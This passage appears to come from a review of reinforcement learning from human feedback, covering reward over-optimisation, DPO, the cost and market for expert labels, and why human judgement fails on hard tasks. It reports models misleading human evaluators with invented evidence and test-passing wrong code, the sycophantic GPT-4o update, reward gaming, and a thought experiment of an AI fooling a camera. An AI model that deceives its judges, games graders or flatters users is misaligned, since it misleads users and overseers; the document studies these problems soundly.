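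Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike any in the training data. If longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, for instance, the reward model would learn to favour length well past the point where it helps. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true quality plus noise, both normally distributed and equally variable. Choosing answers by proxy score then selects equally for quality and luck, so half of any apparent gain is real and true quality still rises.

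With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data gave a higher gold score and less over-optimisation. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. Larger reward models were also less prone to over-optimisation. Policy size hardly mattered, as the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

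Surprisingly, the drift penalty did not change the gold score reached at a given KL, so it had no advantage over stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could depend on their settings. Their set-up also leaves out the errors real labellers make when they choose an answer that only looks good, because the gold model is right by definition.

### Larger reward models and fresh labels

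If more comparisons push the peak higher, the obvious question is how fast. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, answer it with a theorem and a larger version of the same experiment. In their model of the problem, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL that the developers allow. Whichever term is smaller sets the limit, so it pays to optimise harder only as far as the data support it. And the data term grows very slowly.

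In the experiment, a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the labellers, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The best gold score at each dataset size closely fitted the square-root-of-logarithm curve. On that curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons is reached by about 10,000. A plain logarithm fits almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain, but the results clearly rule out gains in proportion to M or even to its square root. Aouad and colleagues added data by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so their smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the early gain may therefore come from the greater variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons.

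Larger reward models help with some errors more than others. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Because paid labels are scarce, they used votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, which gave them 15 million pairs of answers. The models got steadily better at rejecting answers that were well written but wrong, incomplete or irrelevant, the kind that over-optimisation tends to produce. On questions with a definite right answer, mainly the larger models improved. Tests of subjective preference showed no trend. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of those tests favour long or elaborate answers, while their models had become less influenced by style. If so, the tests are partly at fault, but developers still can't rely on scale to capture people's taste.

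Fresh labels address the mismatch directly, because the reward model trains on answers that the current policy writes. Gao and colleagues calculated from their curve that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, each with a new reward model, should add β d ln k to the gold score. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried this with four rounds, again with a model supplying the labels. After one round, hard optimisation drove the gold score below its starting point. After four rounds it stayed positive, though the gains had begun to flatten after the third and some over-optimisation remained. Training the reward model on the comparisons from every round worked best. Reward models trained only on the newest batch, with no more data than in the first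 round, also avoided the collapse, which suggests that the benefit did not come only from having more labels. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was safest, because policies that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover once they had over-optimised. The models were very small, with at most 410 million parameters in the policy and 160 million in the reward model, and the larger of the two reward models did better.

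*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes offline RLHF, which trains on comparisons collected beforehand, from online RLHF, which keeps collecting them during training. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used an online system that updates both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. The system also estimates how uncertain the reward model is about each answer and uses these estimates to choose which pairs to ask about. With a 9-billion-parameter policy, it needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the performance of offline RLHF with 200,000.

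This tenfold saving is consistent with the slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found, because their theorem assumes that nobody chooses the pairs based on earlier answers. The saving suggests that part of the slowness comes from asking uninformative questions. Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but this extrapolates well beyond their 200,000 training prompts. A reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both simulated the human choices and judged the results, so the experiment measures how fast a policy can learn that model's preferences. Real labellers are less consistent, and it is not known how much of the saving would remain with them.

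### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF requires developers to train a reward model and then run reinforcement learning, which can be unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, known as DPO, that trains the policy on the comparisons directly. It starts from the fact that, for any given reward r, the penalised objective has an exact solution, whose derivation *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out:

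$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy π\* takes the starting model's probabilities and raises those of high-reward answers. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for r gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

Z(x) would be hopeless to compute, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and there Z(x) cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

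$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

An answer's score now measures how much more likely the policy has become to write it. If β is 0.1, and training has made the preferred answer ten times more likely and the rejected one ten times less likely, the gap between their scores is 0.46 and the predicted probability that a person chooses the preferred answer is 61%.

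DPO requires one fewer model and one fewer stage of training, but it still needs the same set of human comparisons, D. It is also prone to over-optimisation, which the 2023 paper had left as an open question. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with verdicts from the language model GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Going without a reward model may also hurt performance. Asghari and colleagues tried several ways of updating their policy online without one, and none came close to the version that used a reward model.

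## Why there is never enough human feedback

DPO removes the reward model, but someone still has to make the comparisons. Even if every comparison were correct, developers could run short of them, because sound judgements take time, the people able to make them charge for that time, and a judgement is less useful to a training run the later it arrives.

### Oversight as a budget

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris (2024) thinks the more central problem is that AI systems take too many actions for people to study each one long enough to understand it, even though they could understand any single action given enough time. Discussions of scalable oversight often focus instead on a system whose actions no human could understand, however long they looked.

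The discussion under the post gives the example of a coding agent that submits a change to a program. A reviewer has to rate the change and make sure it doesn't add a security hole, which may mean reading the surrounding code, the agent's tests and the record of everything it tried. The reviewer only needs to know how good this change is, not the best way to make it.

A project with many actions to review can spend only a tiny part of its budget on each, and that amount determines how subtle a flaw reviewers can catch. There is therefore a wide range of actions that reviewers could assess with more money but can't assess for that amount. Shlegeris expects the first dangerous systems to act mostly within this range, because he thinks they won't be much smarter than people. He concedes that the distinction between too expensive to assess and impossible to assess disappears for actions so subtle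 that reviewing one would cost more than the entire project.

He also separates two ways a good but slow review process can fail. Its throughput may be too low, so that a fixed budget yields too few labels, or its latency may be too high, so that the labels come too late. An agent waiting for approval sits idle, and training that updates the model as it goes works worse with old labels because the policy has changed since.

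### What a million dollars buys

If a developer has B dollars, experts charge w dollars an hour and each label takes t hours, the share of N attempts that gets a label is

$$\frac{B}{w\,t\,N}$$

The figures below are an illustration, with a budget of $1 million, a wage of $100 an hour and a million attempts to judge.

| Time per label | Cost per label | Labels for $1 million | Share of attempts | Cost of labelling every attempt |
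|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $16.67 | 60,000 | 6% | $16.7 million |
| 1 hour | $100 | 10,000 | 1% | $100 million |
| 8 hours | $800 | 1,250 | 0.125% | $800 million |

Fifty experts could finish the 1,250 day-long checks in five working weeks. Hiring more would shorten this, but even with one expert per check, the work would take a day. This one-day minimum matters when labels have to be collected in sequence. Asghari and colleagues used nearly 20,000 comparisons and updated their policy after every 64, which makes about 300 rounds. If each comparison took a day, that would be about 300 working days, or more than a year, even with 64 experts working in parallel. Larger batches would be quicker, but the labels would be staler.

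Attempts at a training task are cheap compared with expert judgments of them. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) valued computing power at $15 per million tokens, the price customers then paid for the model Grok 4. It estimated that a typical attempt at a demanding task used 100,000 tokens, or $1.50, and expected this to rise to 500,000 tokens, or $7.50, within a year. Ten minutes of the time of the expert in the table costs more than twice as much as a $7.50 attempt, and a day costs over a hundred times as much. As long as that gap remains, a developer can't buy a million careful verdicts for the price of a million attempts.

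### The market for expert judgement

If a worker paid $15 an hour takes four seconds to compare Atari clips like those used in 2017, each comparison costs less than two cents. In October 2026, recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, a lawyer's eight-hour day costs $3,200, which would pay for about 190,000 of the Atari comparisons.

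AI companies have responded partly by changing what they buy. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI around the start of 2026, interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at the startups that supply them. Much of the trade they describe is in training tasks, each consisting of an instruction to the model and a grader, usually automatic, that scores the result. A task runs inside an environment such as a code repository or a copy of a spreadsheet program. Most interviewees who gave a price put it between $200 and $2,000 per task. A complex software engineering task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Customers pay four or five times as much for exclusive use of a task. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter.

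One task can be used to score many attempts, which lowers the cost per attempt. Erdil and colleagues assume 64 attempts per task in each training run and five runs, or 320 attempts. A $2,000 task then costs $6.25 per scored attempt, compared with $800 for an expert who spends a day on each one. The expert's day goes into writing the task instead of judging each attempt, and the saving ends if the policy finds a way to fool the grader.

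AI labs spend large and growing sums on training data and environments. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by the news site The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Mercor is a company that recruits experts for AI labs. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of another report by The Information, puts its revenue in the first half of 2026 at $614 million, up 70% on a year earlier. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. Mercor paid about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors.

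Two-thirds of $614 million is about $410 million. If the contractors averaged $100 an hour, which is a guess, they worked about 4 million hours, or half a million eight-hour days. So all the work Mercor's contractors did for all its customers in six months would cover only about half of the million day-long checks in the table.

There seems to be less of a shortage of people than of the work they do. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, which announces a $750 million funding round, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), says that the company's network has more than five million experts. He describes them all as getting paid, but $410 million would be about $80 each for half a year, so most of them can have done very little work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, new graduates with advanced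 degrees and people with full-time jobs who work in the evenings. These people are available at short notice, but specialists whose own fields are busy may not be.

One startup founder told Barber and Denain that "finding the experts isn't that hard", but the interviewees find it hard to maintain quality while producing more tasks. They have to manage a growing number of contractors, keep them motivated and check their work. One researcher wondered how a lab could tell that contractors weren't having a language model do the work. Another founder said the main thing holding back the company's revenue was how hard it was to produce more tasks at the required quality.

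Conditions at the cheaper end of the market suggest some of the reasons. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, surveyed 160 American data workers, whose median pay was $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks. Some worked to an estimated time per task, which is the kind of per-action budget that Shlegeris describes, and more than half of them said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% regularly got tasks they had no adequate training for. The sample is small, and both organisations campaign for these workers.

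### Rewards on a fraction of the attempts

If a developer can afford labels for only 6% of the attempts, the other 94% need not go to waste. This is the setting of the 2016 proposal by Amodei and colleagues, which they call semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The system sees its reward on a small set S of its episodes, meaning complete attempts, but has to do well on all N of them:

$$\text{maximise } \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\tau_i), \quad \text{seeing } R(\tau_i) \text{ only for } i \in S$$

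τ_i is the i-th episode and R is the true reward. The system could ignore the unscored episodes and learn only from the scored ones, but this would usually be very slow. Unscored episodes still show what happens after each action. For example, a cleaning robot may learn how bins tip over from nine hundred unscored episodes, and then need only one scored episode to learn that users dislike tipped bins.

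A model can also fill in the missing rewards, as reward models do in RLHF. The office-cleaning robot could learn to use signals that are easier to get, with the user's quick answer predicting the result of a detailed inspection and visible dirt predicting the user's answer. Sweeping dirt under the rug would then gain the robot nothing, because visible dirt would no longer predict the result of the inspection. This seems right only if inspections are frequent enough to find the hidden dirt.

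*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested a first experiment on simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible on a random 10% of episodes, and described success as quite likely. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, published later that year, set a harder problem, in which the reward is available in a small range of settings but the policy has to succeed in a wider range where nobody can compute it. This is harder because those few settings may not resemble the rest at all, whereas a random tenth of the episodes resembles the other nine-tenths.

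Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, applied something close to the 2016 proposal to language models. They trained models on mathematics problems but supplied correct answers for only 20% of the problems. For the rest, they treated the model's most frequent answer over a group of attempts as correct. A model with 8 billion parameters averaged 25.4% on six mathematics tests before training and 44.6% after training with every correct answer. Training with only its own majority answers brought the average to 36.5%. Adding correct answers for a randomly chosen fifth of the problems didn't help, and the average was 35.5%.

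When the majority answer to an unlabelled problem is wrong, training makes that answer more common, so the next majority is more often wrong too. In the runs that used only majority answers, performance rose at first and then collapsed. Training stayed stable when the researchers hid the wrong majority answers from the model. Unlabelled attempts are therefore worth using, but only with some way to tell which guessed answers to trust.

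### Choosing what to label

Wang and colleagues got much better results from the same 20% budget by choosing the problems. Their measure of a label's value is the distance between two sets of instructions to the model, one computed from the correct answer and one from the majority answer:

$$s = \lVert A - \tilde{A} \rVert$$

For each attempt in the group, A lists how strongly training with the correct answer would encourage or discourage it, and Ã does the same for the majority answer. Suppose that eight attempts at a problem give "12" five times and "15" three times. If 12 is correct, the two lists agree, s is zero, and a label would change nothing. If 15 is correct, training with the majority answer would encourage the five wrong attempts and discourage the three correct ones, and s takes its largest possible value for eight attempts, 5.66. If both are wrong, s is 2.83. A label would then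 keep the model from learning a mistake, but the model would learn nothing from the problem because no attempt succeeded.

Nobody can compute s without already having the label, so two small classifiers estimate it from features such as the length of the attempts and how much their answers agree. The first picks out problems on which the majority is probably right, and these keep their majority answers. Of the rest, the problems with the highest estimated s are labelled and the others are dropped from training. This brought the 8-billion-parameter model to 43.6%, one point below the result with full labelling. Some of the gain over random choice must come from dropping doubtful problems, because even choosing by the true value of s gave only 39.5% when the remaining wrong guesses stayed in. The labels were reference answers that already existed, so the experiment only simulates scarcity and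 provides little evidence about problems whose answers are hard to find.

For comparisons between two answers, the basic principle is to avoid asking what one can already predict. In a simple version of the Bradley-Terry model, the amount that a comparison adds to knowledge of the reward is proportional to

$$p(1-p)\,(\Delta\phi)^2$$

where p is the predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer and Δφ measures how much the answers differ in a feature that the reward depends on. At p = 0.5 the first factor is 0.25, and at p = 0.95 it is 0.0475, so a near-certain comparison adds about a fifth as much. Two almost identical answers also have p close to 0.5, but Δφ is then close to zero and the comparison adds next to nothing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* extends the idea to people, since a developer can also choose which annotator to ask.

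How much this helps in practice depends on what the labels are for. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) introduced two methods that select pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, which is nearly the opposite of selecting uncertain comparisons. Such pairs seem to be good for training a policy, even if they are not the best for estimating a reward model. The system needed as little as a sixth of the annotated data to match or beat fixed ways of choosing pairs. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) considers cases such as medical advice, where every label may need a specialist's careful judgement, and proves a problem-dependent bound on the number of labels. Together with the tenfold saving that Asghari and colleagues reported, these results suggest that good selection can make a labelling budget go several times further. In the table above,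 a tenfold saving would make 1,250 day-long labels as useful as 12,500 random ones, which would cover 1.25% of the attempts.

### Many cheap labels or a few good ones

A developer can also vary how much care goes into each label. Shlegeris had asked for research on this trade-off between label quantity and quality, and on how it changes with the size of the model. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied it a few months later in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, using yes-or-no language tasks such as judging whether a proposed answer to a science question is right.

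In their main experiments, a good label is the correct answer and costs $1. A weak label comes from a small language model with half a billion parameters, is sometimes wrong and costs 10 cents. The currency is imaginary, and they have in mind real tasks where a label costs far more. A model with 8 billion parameters trains first on the weak labels and then on the good ones. Mallen and Belrose tried different ways of dividing each budget and recorded the best. They also tried a version in which every training example came with two worked examples in the prompt. These are the averages over three collections of tasks:

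| Budget | Accuracy | Accuracy with two worked examples | Weak labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% |

With very little money, the best plan is to buy only weak labels. They are right more often than not, and the model learns more about the task from 650 of them than from 65 good ones. After enough weak labels, more of them add little, and it is better to spend part of the budget on good labels to correct what the model learned from the weak ones. At $257, the best mix is nine weak labels for every good one, which splits the money roughly evenly between the two kinds. A developer who can afford a few thousand good labels should buy only good ones.

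Choosing which examples got good labels helped a little. When the model trained first on weak labels and then on good labels for the examples where its predictions were least confident, accuracy on a $257 budget rose from 77% to 79%. That gain is close to the margin of error, and there was none at the other budgets. The method also adds a delay, because nobody can start on the good labels until the first stage of training has finished.

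Larger models needed fewer labels. On a broad set of examination questions, even 1,024 good labels didn't reliably bring out the knowledge in an 8-billion-parameter model, while 256 were enough to bring out most of the knowledge in a 70-billion-parameter model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with ten labels, the minimum OpenAI's training service accepts. GPT-4o mini had already had extensive post-training, so the comparison is not quite fair, and Mallen and Belrose call their evidence on model size weak. But it points toward a possibility Shlegeris had raised, that the best way to train very capable models may be with far fewer labels than today, each much more expensive.

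The models could more or less do the tasks already, and mostly learned from the labels which of their abilities to use. Mallen and Belrose expect further difficulties when a model has to write something or act, because it may rarely happen to make a good attempt. They also didn't test what it takes to get above 99% accuracy, which may be the range that matters for a system that looks for security holes.

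### What money can and cannot buy

Labelling a million attempts at $800 each would cost $800 million. This is 800 times a budget of $1 million, but about 4% of the $19 billion that Barber and Denain give as OpenAI's projected spending on computing power for research and development in 2026. A rich company could pay for it if the training run mattered enough.

Erdil and colleagues argue that companies will increasingly want to pay for good tasks. If each attempt uses half a million tokens and a model makes 64 attempts in each of five runs, the computing for a single task costs $2,400. A lab that saves a few hundred dollars by choosing a poor task wastes most of that money. In August 2025 they predicted that labs would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. They sell such tasks themselves, and the prices that Barber and Denain heard some months later were still mostly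 lower. But the argument that data and computing power are worth more together is sound, and Mercor's growth shows that labs are spending more on expertise. Lazarus (2026) reports in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* that Mercor is also buying a maker of training environments, which fits the move from single judgements to reusable tasks.

Spending more money eases the shortage, but the returns fall steeply when it only buys more of the same labels. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would raise the achievable gain by about 9% on the curve that Aouad and colleagues found for reward models.

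Reviewing models' attempts also keeps taking longer. Erdil and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the transcripts of these attempts grow fivefold each year. If a token is three-quarters of a word and a reviewer reads 250 words a minute, a transcript of 20,000 tokens takes an hour to read and one of 500,000 takes 25 hours. Reviewers can skip much of a transcript, but at that rate of growth, a budget that covers every transcript this year would cover a fifth of them next year.

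Extra money helps least when feedback is slow to arrive. A city needs ten years to see how its bus network turns out, and no budget can shorten that wait.

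## Why human judgement fails on hard tasks

Even if a developer had the money and patience to have people label every attempt, the labels would not be enough if those people tended to make the same mistakes.

### Random and systematic error

Imagine that a model can answer a question in two ways, one right and one wrong, and that many people compare the two answers without conferring. On a plain question, each person has a 60% chance of choosing the right answer. On a misleading question, the wrong answer looks slightly better and the chance is only 40%. The majority then chooses the right answer this often:

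| People asked | Plain question | Misleading question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

A large enough group will outvote the random errors people make on the plain question. But most people make the same systematic error on the misleading question, so asking more people only makes the majority more certain to be wrong.

RLHF amplifies both results. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a 60% preference corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the exact solution of the penalised objective, the odds of writing the preferred answer grow by a factor of e^(gap/β). If β is 0.1, that factor is

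$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/0.1} = 1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

A model that started out writing the two answers equally often would end up writing the preferred one about 98% of the time. People who are wrong four times in ten on the plain question would therefore train a model that is nearly always right, but the same procedure would produce a model that is nearly always wrong on the misleading question. Unlike over-optimisation, this failure doesn't depend on a flaw in the reward model, because even a perfect reward model would predict the mistaken preference.

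### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Systematic error is much more likely on some tasks than on others. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) described the general problem as giving yes-or-no verdicts without access to the ground truth, often on "fuzzy" tasks that may have no single clear answer. One of his examples is judging whether anyone was harmed during a long series of actions by an AI agent.

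In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones, a distinction they credit to Leike. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer, as they do about a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, for example about what a research paper implies for its field.

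Many fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though the rule for doing so is hard to write down. Bowkis and colleagues use the term "hard-to-supervise" only for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their example is the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves travelled through. Most physicists accepted it without good evidence until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 changed their minds. Surveying more physicists in 1880 would not have corrected the error, because most of them shared it.

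Human judgement can also fail on tasks with a clear correct answer if the judge lacks time or knowledge. For example, whether a program works for every input is a precise question, but a reviewer with ten minutes may well get it wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training for human approval makes the remaining errors harder to catch. Suppose a model makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, or 74 in total. If training then removes exactly the errors they caught, 8 obvious and 18 subtle ones remain. The model is much better, but the same reviewers now catch only 9 of the 26 errors, or 35%. Someone who judged the model by the number of errors found would think it had gone from 74 errors to 9, when it had actually gone from 100 to 26.

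In this example, training only removes errors, but it could also add subtle ones if they help an answer win approval. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make some mistakes that no person would make, which reviewers may not think to look for. Their case rests on argument rather than experiment, and it concerns AI systems that do research on AI safety. They acknowledge that many of the errors current models make are still fairly easy to catch.

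### Judges who know less than the model

GPQA, a question set published in 2023, gives one measure of how well clever people do outside their own field. Specialists wrote its 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from other fields got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. They spent over half an hour per question on average and had unrestricted use of the web. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect.

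After half an hour of effort, the non-experts therefore scored nine percentage points above guessing. The figures don't show whether their errors were random or systematic. If the wrong answers were spread evenly over the other three options, each would get 22%, and the most common answer in a large enough group would still be correct. If most people chose the same tempting wrong option, the most common answer would be wrong. A developer could get correct labels by pooling answers in the first case but not in the second, even though the average score is the same in both.

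Other studies suggest why judges might make the same mistakes. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. A model can improve all of these without being right more often, and judges who rely on them will tend to be wrong about the same answers. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students judged AI answers to problems about digital logic circuits. On the seven questions where no model matched the official solution, 68% of the students' judgements called a wrong answer correct. This figure probably overstates how easily the answers fooled them, because the students were judging which model had the correct answer, which may have encouraged them to pick one.

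### Training that makes judges worse

These studies measure how well people judge a given set of answers. Training a model to win people's approval could make its answers harder to judge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how much harder, using two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model answered a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a given problem.

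For the story questions, one model was trained against a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on such arguments, and another against a reward model built from general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

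Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes for a story question and ten minutes for a program, and they earned more when they judged correctly. The false positive rate in this table is the share of wrong outputs they accepted as right.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
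|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models had hardly become more accurate. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than a coin toss, so the evaluators' mistakes on those outputs must have been partly systematic, and a majority vote might have been worse than a single verdict.

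The evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained model's answers. They used the full three minutes on the story questions before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Those programs had more tangled logic and fewer functions, so evaluators relied on their own tests instead of reading the code. Wrong programs often passed all the tests. On the story questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence, and one evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics it had made up.

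Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the set-up practically forced the model to bluff. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but the program cut them to 482 during training. By GPT-4o's assessment, this left 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward models were not given the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The program also cut short about a third of the programming problems, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code.

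When Chandna and colleagues used a newer model and supplied the full stories, training against the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only this setting and did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real judges don't have full information either, but Wen and colleagues' paper does not mention this choice.

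The criticism seems right about what caused the effect, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It still shows that a model rewarded for sounding right, by a judge who can't check its answers, learns to fool real people as well as the reward model. Developers can avoid this on story questions by showing the judge the story, but not on tasks where nobody has the equivalent of the story.

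### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that its responses favoured pleasing users over being honest or useful to them. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

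OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested on its own. One was a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from a few days earlier, blames too much focus on short-term feedback.

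Before the release, OpenAI had offered the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them named sycophancy, and the company's pre-deployment checks did not test for it. OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

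OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. But the case fits the pattern of systematic error well. ChatGPT's users give so many ratings that random errors should have averaged out, leaving a shared preference for agreement. The trial with users couldn't reveal the problem because it measured roughly the same preference that the new reward had trained the model to satisfy. The testers who had doubts were using a different standard, though they couldn't say exactly what it was.

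### Experts who disagree

If ordinary users are unreliable, a developer can hire specialists. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages from people in distress. The answers came from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. After a 90-minute session practising with the scale together, the psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and correctness.

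The psychiatrists agreed poorly in their ratings. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities. The usual minimum for fair agreement is 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed more on answers about suicide and self-harm than on answers about attention deficit disorder.

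The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether the chatbot had made its limits clear. One gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for this, while another averaged 3.8. In interviews, the stricter one said an answer earned a high mark only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't pose as therapy.

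Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings produces a standard that none of the experts holds. That seems right, and it means the average depends on who is on the panel. Three raters are too few to show how common each view is. Adding more psychiatrists would make the average more stable, but it would then reflect the mix of opinions in the profession rather than a correct answer. A more specific scale could have removed this disagreement by saying whether the reminder was compulsory, but someone would still have had to decide that.

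Disagreement between experts can also hide the differences a developer wants to measure. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts rated analyses of lung cancer data by AI agents with and without extra written guidance. On average, the two experts' ratings of the same analysis differed by 0.67 points, while the ratings of the two kinds of agent differed by only 0.39.

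### Eliciting latent knowledge

A model's internal calculations may contain the fact that makes an answer wrong, even when the people judging the answer don't know that fact. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem of getting a model to report such facts. In the paper's thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The system predicts what the security camera will show for any series of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video they would rate highest.

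Some series of actions would let a thief take the diamond and then make the camera show a picture of it. People would rate that video highly, but for the system to predict the video correctly, its prediction must account for something happening to the camera. The obvious remedy is to train an extra part of the model, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Developers could train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer.

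Two very different reporters would do equally well in that training. The direct translator translates what the system has inferred into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video and reports that.

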